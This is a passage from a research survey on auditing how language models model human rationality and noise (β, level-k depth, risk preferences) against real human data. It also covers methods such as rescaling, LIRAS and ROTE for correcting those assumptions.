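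One result from the histories shows why actions can mislead. Against level-9 opponents in the money request game, the models' forecasts were almost exactly right, and the best response was 50. But the models asked for 70, the level-0 choice, in 64 of 80 trials. A researcher who saw only the actions would conclude that the models had not thought about the opponent at all.

The study's main limitation as an audit of assumptions about people is its system prompt, which begins "You are a rational game-theory player." The study therefore measures how well models can reason about an opponent when told to be rational, not how deeply they expect people to reason. A researcher could measure that expectation by removing the sentence, describing the opponent only as a person chosen at random, providing no history and asking the model for a forecast.

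### Forecasting players with known strategies

A language model can also watch a game without playing, so its choices don't affect the result. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had models watch 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors between two programmed players and name each player's strategy from a list of 19. Some strategies on the list had fixed probabilities, such as half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors. Others reacted to the opponent, for example by copying the last move.

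The table shows the share of rounds in which a model named both strategies correctly.

| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock against always paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two players with different fixed mixtures | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed probabilities against a reactive player | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

Wang and Liu also converted each pair of named strategies into a forecast of wins, draws and losses, and scored it. This score can be high even when the model has misidentified a player's strategy. A player who picks among the three moves at random wins, draws and loses a third of the time against any opponent, so a model that identifies the random player gets a perfect score regardless of the strategy it names for the other player.

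*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger version of the task and ruled out one possible explanation there for the near-zero rates for the reactive player, that the moves contained too little evidence. The paper compared seven model configurations with a maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the strategy on the list that makes the observed moves most probable. The estimator identified every strategy correctly with either 100 or 1,000 rounds of data.

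The language models did worse on the same data. All seven were less accurate on average for reactive strategies than for fixed ones, although the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5. When the history grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, every model became less accurate on the fixed strategies, and nearly all became less accurate on the reactive ones. An auditor who gives a model more of a simulated agent's behaviour could therefore get a less accurate answer.

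Naming a strategy and predicting its next move are also different skills. When Wang and colleagues supplied the true history at every step, DeepSeek's reasoning mode predicted the next move correctly 93.3% of the time and GPT-5 82.5%. DeepSeek's chat mode was correct 52.5% of the time, and 66.7% when it had named the player correctly. Matching a player's overall move frequencies is even weaker evidence than naming its strategy, because in 41.8% of 282 wrong identifications, the strategy named had almost the same mix of rock, paper and scissors as the right one. The researcher should therefore score each forecast against the player's actual move after that particular history.

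These players follow fixed rules and have no beliefs about their opponents, so the results concern pattern recognition more than the depth of reasoning attributed to the players. The same design would measure attributed depth if the list contained level-1, level-2 and level-3 players. The list also made the task easier for the estimator, which only had to choose among the listed strategies.

### Depth fitted to models' own play

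In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted models of strategic reasoning to the play of 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people. In one game, an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. The agents and people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that played the employer. The most sophisticated of the fitted models had one parameter for how quickly a player learns from the employer's past choices and another for how much the player allows for their own influence on the employer.

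Among people, the parameters were related to behavior as expected. Participants who gave more weight to their own influence switched more often and earned more. These relationships were weaker and incomplete among language models, because the agents in each group were repeated runs of one model with one prompt, and their fitted values hardly varied. Fifty such runs are closer to one person playing fifty times than to fifty people, so the agents had few differences for the parameters to explain. Sohail and colleagues concluded that they could interpret these results only for the human participants.

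The best-fitting model could also be badly wrong, as with the misspecified planner families discussed earlier. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in 1.4% of rounds, but the model that best fitted its choices, a simple learner that ignores the opponent's thinking, worked in 66% of rounds in simulation.

The three language models tested with and without a request for a forecast all earned more when the prompt made them predict the employer's move first. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 cents a round even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better play does not prove better forecasts. Asking for a forecast also changed how the models played, which is another reason to ask for forecasts in a separate conversation.

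In the second game, a form of rock-paper-scissors with neutral letters, the opponents reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 adapted to all three, usually playing one level above the opponent, and earned more against the deeper ones. People adapted reliably only to level 0. The comparison favours GPT-5 somewhat, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them. The researchers inferred the depth that players attributed to their opponents from the players' moves, so the estimates again assume that players act on their beliefs.

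*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the two-thirds game, each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread over several levels. Raising the temperature widened the cluster but did not produce a mixture of levels. Guesses mostly fell as the models grew to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature. That number is two steps down from 100 and isn't on the ladder that starts at 50. The model may have reasoned that no winning guess can exceed 66.7 and that, if everyone knows this, none can exceed 44.4.

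Teo also ran a ten-round game in which four players chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. Even when the prompt identified the last round, in which a selfish player has no reason to contribute, the largest model gave its usual amount at all but one temperature. Teo concluded that these models retrieve one level of reasoning for a type of game and keep it. GPT-5's results show that this isn't true of all language models, and Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark stopped cooperating in the last round.

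A model that always plays at one level could still expect people to reason at different levels. To find out, the researcher should ask it what share of players will choose each range of guesses, not just what the average will be. A forecast average of 33.3 fits both a crowd of level-1 players and a crowd in which 40% are at level 0 and 60% at level 2.

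## Comparing the recovered assumptions with how people behave

To test whether a language model's assumptions about people are right, a researcher needs people's actual choices on the same questions. The researcher fits the same planner family separately to those choices and to the model's predictions of them, then compares the fitted parameters.

Suppose, for illustration, that people can take $10 for certain or a coin flip that pays either a larger sum or nothing. A simple planner for this choice has two parameters, β and c, where c is how much a person will give up in average winnings to avoid risk. The log-odds of taking the flip are β × (average payoff of the flip − 10 − c).

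| | Take a flip for $22 | Take a flip for $30 | Fitted β | Fitted c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 69% | 0.4 | $3 |
| Predictions of model A | 60% | 88% | 0.4 | $0 |
| Predictions of model B | 17% | 83% | 0.8 | $3 |

Model A is right about how noisy people are but leaves out their dislike of risk. Model B captures the dislike of risk but assumes people are twice as consistent as they are. If the researcher asked only which option a person would choose, model A would name the flip both times and look perfectly rational. Model B would match the majority of people both times, so its answers wouldn't reveal its error about noise.

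### Predicting 9,831 gambles

The best-known comparison with human data, by Liu and colleagues, used answers of this second kind. The gambles come from choices13k, a dataset in which at least 15 people answered each problem five times. The researchers kept the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave participants feedback. They asked five language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to predict which of two gambles a person would choose. The table shows how closely the predictions agreed with the rule of always taking the higher expected value (the average payoff), and with the choices people made.

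| | Highest expected value, no reasoning | Highest expected value, with reasoning | Human choices, no reasoning | Human choices, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the highest expected value. With reasoning, all five models predicted more rational choices than people make. Reasoning also brought predictions closer to the human choices for every model that could be compared with and without it, so the low correlations without reasoning probably come more from poor arithmetic than from a realistic view of people.

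The researchers fitted 18 models of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's predictions to see what it assumed about people when it did not reason. Simple rules of thumb fitted worst. Expected utility, in which extra money is worth less the more one has, fitted much better than expected value (a mean squared error of 0.114 against 0.161). Prospect theory, which also lets people distort probabilities, improved on expected utility by less than 0.001. The best fit, with an error of 0.098, was a mixture model in which people usually take probabilities at face value and occasionally ignore them. The same mixture model also fits human choices best, but with an S-shaped distortion of probabilities as its second component. GPT-4 Turbo may assume that people occasionally ignore probabilities, or it may have ignored them itself when making its predictions.

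In another variation, GPT-4o predicted the choices of a monkey. When it used reasoning, the correlation between its predictions and the choices with the highest expected value was 0.87, compared with 0.96 or 0.97 when it predicted for men and women of various ages. The correlation with real human choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. Purely random errors would have lowered both correlations, so some of the mistakes GPT-4o predicted for monkeys must be ones that people make.

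### What the correlation leaves out

The figure of 0.48 for people seems to describe the majority choice in each gamble, because the reported correlation and squared error are consistent only if every human answer is a plain yes or no. If so, the majority chose the option with the higher expected value in 74% of gambles, and GPT-4o predicted that choice in 97%. Taking a majority removes most random error, as does asking GPT-4o for a single answer. The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is therefore mainly evidence about bias, and only weak evidence about the β that GPT-4o attributes to people.

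Liu and colleagues also asked what percentage of people would choose each gamble, which is the better question for an audit. GPT-4o's correlation with the highest expected value fell to 0.85, and its squared error against the human proportions fell from 0.164 to 0.128. Its correlation with those proportions also fell, from 0.61 to 0.58. The percentages were less extreme than the single answers but did not better predict which gambles people prefer. Fitting β and the biases would separate a change in how extreme the predictions are from a change in the predicted preferences.

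Some of the assumed rationality may have come from the prompt. It described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and an auditor should repeat the test without that phrase. It also said that the person would receive a bonus of 10% of any winnings, with no deduction for losses. This rule can change which option is best. For example, a coin flip that wins or loses $20 has an average payoff of zero, so the correct choice under the benchmark is $3 for certain. But the flip earns an average bonus of $1 and the certain option earns $0.30, so anyone who maximises the bonus will take the flip, which the benchmark counts as a mistake.

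One table in the paper gives a correlation of only about 0.54 between GPT-4o's reasoned predictions and the highest expected value. The table's figures for these predictions are nearly the same as those for human choices, so they are probably a copying error.

### When the same people look biased or noisy

Fitting parameters also leaves questions open. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) fitted one family of planners to the choices of 360 people and 20 language models facing the same gambles. The models were choosing for themselves, but the human fits still give reason for caution in any audit.

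The researchers used two versions of prospect theory. The standard version has one β and a separate parameter for loss aversion. In gambles that involve only losses, these two parameters are multiplied together, so they cannot be estimated separately from the choices. When fitted to people's choices, this version gave extreme risk aversion and a severe distortion of probabilities. The other version has one β for gains and another for losses. It gave people nearly the same risk preference and probability weighting as GPT-5.1 and attributed the whole difference to consistency. People's β for losses was 0.01, the lowest value the program allowed, compared with 802 for GPT-5.1. Both versions fitted about equally well. An auditor could therefore conclude from the same data either that people are biased or that they are noisy, and would then fault a language model for missing whichever trait the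 chosen version showed.

The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and more varied questions would help. The human values also depended on how the gambles were presented. When participants saw a list of past outcomes instead of stated probabilities, their β was 7 for both gains and losses. A language model therefore has to be compared with people who saw the same format.

### Evidence from newer models

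Nobody appears to have repeated the whole gambles study on 2026 models, but several later results are relevant. Newer models choose rationally when making their own decisions. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99% of gambles that were better on average than the sure option and 3% of those that were worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84% of the better gambles and 11% of the worse ones.

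Language models still do not predict people reliably. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data, including choices13k. A uniform guess would score 0, and a perfect match to the distribution of human answers would score 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and more reasoning did not help.

Language models sometimes err towards caution rather than towards the highest expected value. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini made simulated people more risk-averse than the real ones. The models were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. A fitted risk preference would show the direction of this error, which would be lost in a general statement that language models overestimate human rationality.

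### How people act, and how people expect others to act

People misjudge one another, so a model can be compared either with how people behave or with how they expect others to behave. Liu and colleagues made the second comparison using a 2017 experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, taking a single black candy over a bag of four others is strong evidence of liking black candy, while taking the only bag on offer is no evidence. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of an observer who treats choosers as rational.

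The language models compared the choices two at a time. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. When the items were electric shocks instead of candy, GPT-4o with reasoning was closer to people (0.87) than to the best rational model (0.74), so it seems to share some of people's departures from the theory. However, a ranking shows which of two choices is stronger evidence but not how strong either one is, so an observer who assumes a β of 1 could produce almost the same ranking as one who assumes a β of 4.

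No one asked people to predict others' choices in these 9,831 gambles, so GPT-4o's predictions could be more rational than a human forecaster's or about as rational. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they actually were.

Liu and colleagues propose treating the two standards as separate targets and training different models for them. A simulator clearly needs the model trained to match what people do. For example, an employer who wants to predict how many staff will join a pension scheme has to account for those who never open the email about it.

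An assistant may need to model both how people behave and how they interpret the behaviour of others. To work out what a user wants, it should model how people actually behave. Suppose a user whose β is 1 picks a window seat once. An observer who assumes a β of 4 would be almost certain that the user likes window seats, and many people might agree. An assistant that assumed the correct β would be much less sure, and would ask before booking the next ten flights. How people interpret behaviour matters when they will draw conclusions from the assistant's own actions. If a household robot hands someone the second-best knife, that person will probably look for a reason, and the robot can avoid the misunderstanding only if it expects people to see its choice as deliberate.

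### Can a model trained on text contain human error?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that the gap between models and people in strategic games is structural. On this account, a human move is the textbook solution plus a term δ, produced by limited memory, attention and time. A language model was trained on the solutions to well-known games and retrieves them, so those limits never affect its moves. In Teo's view, prompting a model to be loss-averse does not count against the theory, because the model is then retrieving examples of loss-averse people. Reasoning models do compute, but they are limited by computing budget and context length. Their errors should therefore change with the budget but not with whether the opponent is a named individual, which does affect human errors.

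Teo presents no new data but says the theory would be refuted if a model made errors that follow the human pattern, either in a well-known game without a prompt that encourages them or in a new game whose solution is not in the model's training text.

Some of the evidence that Teo collects fits the argument badly. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is never to cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further from the textbook solution than people were. The argument also concerns how models play rather than how they expect people to play. A model can predict that someone will forget a password without having a poor memory itself, if its training text describes people who forget passwords.

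A more direct test compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further towards answers that people approve of. The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model gave to 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games.

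| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within the bargaining game. Aligned models matched people's behavior better in the first round, winning 61 pairs to 32, but base models matched it better from the second round on, winning 82 to 4. Training on text alone therefore seems to teach a model something about how people retaliate and build reputations, which later training hides. Asking the models to predict a human did not remove the difference. In a related result, Hu and colleagues found that instruction training improved predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided.

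These results weaken the structural claim, but they don't explain why models miss human error in gambles, since aligned models were the better predictors of lottery choices. They are also based on correlations, so they don't show which version has the more realistic β. The people in these games were also playing against language models, and most of them had not been told this.

Teo's idea of retrieval fits one result well. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to answer new ones as that person. These "digital twins" showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic published test, but did not reproduce it in a newly designed one. The model had apparently learned the published finding without the tendency behind it.

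Retrieval can thus reproduce famous human errors but miss the errors people make in new situations. Training on human choices can go further. Marantz and Plonsky (2025) found in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on human choices between lotteries described in words, predicted people's choices better than hybrid models that included behavioural theory. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such models cannot represent human error at all. An audit should collect its human data on unfamiliar problems, because a model may match people on famous ones from memory.

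### Agreement between models and agreement on reasons

Agreement among language models cannot replace human data, because the models may share the same errors. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested six models that simulated survey respondents in 12 countries and found that they shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Six models could all attribute a β of 2 to people whose β is 1, and comparing the models with each other would not reveal the error.

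About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared one country with another. Subtracting the error measured in seven countries also reduced the average error in the other five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The survey asked for opinions, and it is not yet known whether errors about noise or planning carry over between groups in the same way.

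The amount of human data a model can replace also varies by subject. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures this amount as the number of human observations a standard machine-learning program would need to predict as well as the model does. In a long-running survey of American households, that number was considerable for some economic variables and much smaller for others.

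A model can also predict a person's choice correctly but get their reasons wrong. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, showed three sunscreen concepts to 94 women in India, who rated how likely they were to buy each one and explained why. The researchers coded each explanation for seven reasons, such as price or trust in the claims, and marked whether each reason counted for or against buying. Adding these reasons to information about the woman and the product substantially improved predictions of her rating. Reasons generated by language models sounded plausible but often repeated the product description.

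If a woman rejects the sunscreen at 1,299 rupees because of its price, a discount may win her over, but if she distrusts its claims, it probably won't. A simulator that predicts the rejection but gets the reason wrong is therefore likely to mispredict her response to a discount. The sample is small, and the women wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, so some may be made-up justifications.

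### An average β that describes nobody

People differ in how consistently they choose, and an average can hide this. Suppose half of a group always takes the better of two options and the other half picks at random. If the options differ by one unit, the group takes the better one 75% of the time, which implies a β of 1.1, although nobody in the group has that β. If they differ by three units, a β of 1.1 predicts 96%, but the group stays at 75%. A language model that attributed a β of 1.1 to everyone would match the human data for the one-unit difference but not for the three-unit difference.

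The researcher should therefore collect many choices from each participant, fit a β to each person who made enough choices, and compare the whole spread of β values with the spread the language model predicts. The proportions that Liu and colleagues used cannot show this spread because they pool everyone who answered a gamble.

Current models seem to make people too alike. In 154 of the 164 outcomes in the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the real participants'. Some narrowing is inevitable if each answer is a best guess, since best guesses vary less than the people they describe, but a simulator has to reproduce the full range. The average correlation between twins and the people they modeled was only 0.20. Using all 500 answers gave an accuracy of 0.748, hardly better than the 0.746 from using demographic facts such as age, income and region.

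The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. If the same is true of attributed β, it could match the average participant in an online study and still be wrong for the users who differ most from that participant. Reporting the comparison separately for each group, along with the group's size, would show where this happens.

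## Correcting or replacing the model's assumptions after an audit

If the parameters a language model attributes to people differ from those of real people, the researcher can adjust the model's probabilities, have an explicit planner choose the actions, or train the model further, for example on a Bayesian assistant's guesses. The remedy has to match the error, because adjusting the probabilities, the easiest option, corrects only the noise level.

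### Rescaling the probabilities

To rescale a language model's answers, the researcher raises each action's probability q(a) to a power k and divides by the total, so that the new probabilities q′(a) sum to one. For any two actions a and b,

ln [q′(a) / q′(b)] = k ln [q(a) / q(b)]

Multiplying the log-odds by a positive k can't change their sign, so the more likely action stays more likely. If the answers follow the Boltzmann rule, this rescaling multiplies β by k, as sampling at a temperature of 1/k does, but here the researcher picks k to match human data.

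The two models from the previous section's coin-flip example show what this can and can't repair. People chose between $10 for certain and a coin flip that paid either a larger sum or nothing. Model A had the right β but left out people's dislike of risk, while model B assumed twice the true β.

| | Take a flip for $22 | Take a flip for $30 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 69% |
| Model B | 17% | 83% |
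| Model B, rescaled with k = 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Model A | 60% | 88% |
| Model A, rescaled with k = 0.3 | 53% | 65% |

Rescaling repairs model B completely. For model A, the best k is 0.3, but the model still predicts that most people take the $22 flip. Rescaling improves its score but lowers its β from the correct value of 0.4 to 0.12. A researcher who looked only at the score might think the correction had worked.

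A wrong horizon causes the same difficulty. Suppose a model assumes that people look four steps ahead, and so assigns a probability of 0.13 to someone waiting six steps for 10 points instead of taking 6 now. If 78% of people actually wait, a smaller k can raise the predicted probability towards 0.50 but not above it.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the raw score that a model gives each option as a fixed utility, with a random error added when the model chooses. In this framework, temperature sets the size of that error. A bias is part of the utilities, so no temperature removes it.

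Rescaling a model's answer probabilities is worth trying when the model is overconfident. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) fitted a temperature to each model to bring its probabilities on test questions closer to the distribution of human answers. The larger models put almost all their probability on one option and needed higher temperatures.

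Unlike rescaling, changing how the researcher obtains the probabilities can change the ranking of the answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked language models how various groups of people would answer survey questions. They read the model's probabilities for the answer letters and, separately, had it state a percentage for each answer. On average across three models, the two methods gave different top answers for 37% of questions from the World Values Survey.

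The stated percentages were also closer to the human answers. Their average distance was 29% across six models and three sets of questions, on a scale where 0% means identical and 100% means no overlap. On one of those sets, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 reduced the distance for the letter probabilities of GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B only from about 61% to 47%. The researchers recommend a weighted average of the two methods, which was 34% from the human answers but usually kept the top answer from the letter probabilities. This is a sensible compromise for describing what a model will output, but the stated percentages alone predicted people better.

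Adding randomness can also make a simulation worse. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave three models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. They then compared the correlations between questionnaires with those among 2,058 people. Raising the temperature above a model's default increased the error every time. People's answers vary partly because people differ in consistent ways, which a higher temperature doesn't reproduce.

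### LIRAS: a written agent and an explicit planner

If the audit finds a bias or a wrong horizon, the researcher can stop using the language model's action probabilities and have the model describe the situation while a conventional planner works out what the person would do. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, LIRAS, which uses four steps to interpret videos of characters moving around a grid.

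1. A language model reads the instructions and writes the rules of the world in a formal planning language, including the objects, the possible actions and their effects.
2. It writes a file describing the agent: the goals and beliefs the agent might have, what each action might cost, and what the agent can see.
3. A vision model reads each square of each video frame, and the program works out which actions the agent took.
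4. A planner computes the cheapest route to each possible goal and converts the values into Boltzmann probabilities. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, belief or cost.

The researchers compared the system's conclusions with people's judgments. In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and the observer judges what the student wants and believes. In another, an astronaut crosses several kinds of terrain, and the observer judges how tiring each terrain is and how much the astronaut values the packages along the way. The table gives the correlations with human judgments.

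| | Student's beliefs | Student's desires | Value of packages | Cost of terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Same written agent, but the language model draws the conclusions | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| OpenAI's o3, asked directly | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The second row shows how much the explicit calculation contributes. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could describe the agent well enough for the planner, but could not draw sensible conclusions from its own description. On five versions of a maze game, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 for LIRAS and from 0.52 to 0.81 for o3, which was slightly ahead on two versions. All the language models compared are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

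One maze example works like a counterfactual query. A player walks towards a blue key on the right. When each key opened only one door, people thought the player wanted gem B, because the player could have used closer keys to reach the other gems. When people saw the same video but read that keys could be reused, they judged gems A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while the language models on their own still favoured B.

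In LIRAS, the noise level is set by a line in the agent file. The prompt includes a field named "Temperature", with the question "How rational is the agent?" and a default value of 1. The temperature is 1/β, so an auditor who thinks people are less consistent can raise it and rerun the inference.

The auditor also has to check the costs, because the noise level depends on them too. Suppose one route is two steps longer than another. At a temperature of 1, an agent takes the shorter route with probability 0.88 if each step costs 1, and with probability 0.98 if each step costs 2. A language model that writes larger costs therefore makes people seem more rational, even if the temperature stays the same. Fixing the cost of an ordinary step at 1 would prevent this.

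Other assumptions are in the planner's code, namely that the agent updates its beliefs correctly from everything it sees and plans all the way to the goal. An auditor who found that people forget things or look only a few steps ahead would have to rewrite that code. LIRAS also needs an explicit list of possible actions and has been built for simple grids, so it can't yet replace a language model in the open-ended situations that made language models attractive.

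### ROTE: behaviour as short programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a routine. An observer can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Its system, ROTE, shows a language model a series of someone's actions and has it write about 30 short Python programs that might have produced them. Each program outputs one next action for any situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the error rate ε equally among the other actions. It uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fit the observed actions, then combines their predictions.

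The error rate ε controls how quickly ROTE discards an explanation. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, a wrong prediction lowers a program's probability by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted the right action. With an ε of 0.3, the factor is about 12.

The main test used a small grid where agents patrolled or carried coloured blocks. The researchers wrote ten scripts for simulated agents and had ten people act out the same tasks. The third column of the table shows results from a household simulator, where the system had to predict which tool an AI agent would use next. Each figure is for the best-performing version of the method.

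| | Scripted agents, several moves ahead | People, several moves ahead | Household agents, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Language model asked directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |

Guessing at random among the six moves would score 17%, so the other two methods learned almost nothing about the people. ROTE predicted people's next moves about as well as 25 human observers did. It beat the observers on some repetitive patterns, such as walking in an L shape, but did worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test also favoured ROTE, because the people had been told to follow a routine. People deciding for themselves what to do might be harder to describe with a short program.

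An auditor can read both ε and the programs. A program that searches for the shortest path represents the agent as a careful planner, while one that always steps towards the nearest block represents it as short-sighted. The code can also contain noise that ε doesn't cover. For example, one of the published programs picks its next move at random, even though the prompt specifies programs without randomness.

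ε is a fixed error rate and not a β, so if people make fewer mistakes when more money is involved, ROTE will miss this unless a program includes it. ROTE also predicts actions only, so it can't tell an assistant what the user wants.

### What a wrong assumption costs

*Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, tests the effect of assuming the wrong planner in simulations of 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible rewards. An observer that assumed a biased person was Boltzmann-noisy, with a β of 10, sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

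An approximate correction can avoid much of this loss. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still learned far more than one who assumed noise. Even mixing up two kinds of short-sightedness did little harm by comparison. When observing someone who planned only a short way ahead, an observer who assumed steep discounting did better than one who assumed noise. Adding the missing bias after an audit therefore seems more important than estimating its exact strength.

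These results are consistent with the proofs, described earlier, that even a tiny error in the discount factor removes any guarantee about the inferred reward, because the proofs concern the worst case and the simulations measure average results. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) reports a similar contrast. Small errors in the model of a person can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses them. But under assumptions the paper describes as reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

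Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that some irrational people are easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, provided the observer knows how they are irrational. A rational person always takes the better of two options, however small the difference. A person with a β of 1 takes it 73% of the time when it is better by one unit and 95% of the time when it is better by three, so an observer who knows β can infer how strong the preference is from how often the person chooses the worse option.

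Short-sightedness can help in the same way. In a driving simulation, the observer had to work out which of four rewards a driver was pursuing. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. For these drivers, the observer's average log score was equivalent to assigning the true reward a probability of 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

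These gains depend on knowing the bias precisely, and all the people were simulated. Still, they suggest that lowering β is not always a safe correction, because it makes the observer more cautious but also discards the information in a person's characteristic mistakes.

### Mistakes that people recognise in others

Human observers seem to use this kind of information. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared people's judgments with a Boltzmann model and with a planner that can err by confusing its goal with a similar one, planning only a few steps ahead, or carrying out an unintended action.

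In the first experiment, 18 people watched a player in a maze collect keys to reach one of three gems. In one video, the player uses a key on the first door to the red gem and then cannot open the second. As soon as the first door opened, people inferred that the player wanted the red gem, and so did the model that included planning mistakes. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the player could still reach.

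In the second experiment, 27 people watched someone stack lettered blocks to spell a word. When the stack read "paer", people inferred that the word was "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely because it was fewer moves away.

Across all the videos, the model that accounts for mistakes correlated with human judgments at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, better than the Boltzmann model in both. But the Boltzmann model, which treats mistakes as noise, did slightly better on mistaken actions in the maze. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, possibly because those mistakes took only one or two moves to undo, and noise may be an adequate description of mistakes that brief.

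The fitted values suggest another reason to prefer the more detailed model. The best β for the Boltzmann model was 0.125 in the maze, the lowest value tested, and 2 in the block task. A researcher who corrected β using one task would have been off by a factor of 16 on the other. In the more detailed model, the planning budget and the rate of unintended actions were the same in both tasks, but the noise in its search for a plan differed. The researchers tried only two or three values of each parameter, so this is weak evidence that they carry over between tasks.

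These are people's judgments of others. If the system has to predict actions, the researcher would still need to fit a model of the same kinds of mistake to data on people's own choices.

### New users and new releases

A correction that is exactly right for simulated agents can still be wrong for people. A model rescaled to match an agent with a β of 1 is accurate for real users only if they also have a β of 1. The target therefore has to come from human choices, and the researcher should test the correction on people and tasks that weren't used to fit it.

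Simulating users with language models doesn't avoid this problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites similar findings about models trained to follow instructions. An assistant tuned on such simulated users could learn to expect clear, consistent choices that real users don't make.

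An audit also applies only to the release it tested. Lee and Wang repeated their questionnaire test on three successive 70-billion-parameter releases of Llama. The table compares the simulated correlations with the human ones for 14 pairs of questionnaires.

| Release | Agreement with human correlations | Right direction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.68 | 93% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.70 | 93% | 0.32 |
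| Llama 3.3 | 0.65 | 71% | 0.40 |

The drop from 93% to 71% is a difference of only three pairs, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a newer release predicts people better. Shapira and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a base model into an assistant improved some predictions of human choices and worsened others.

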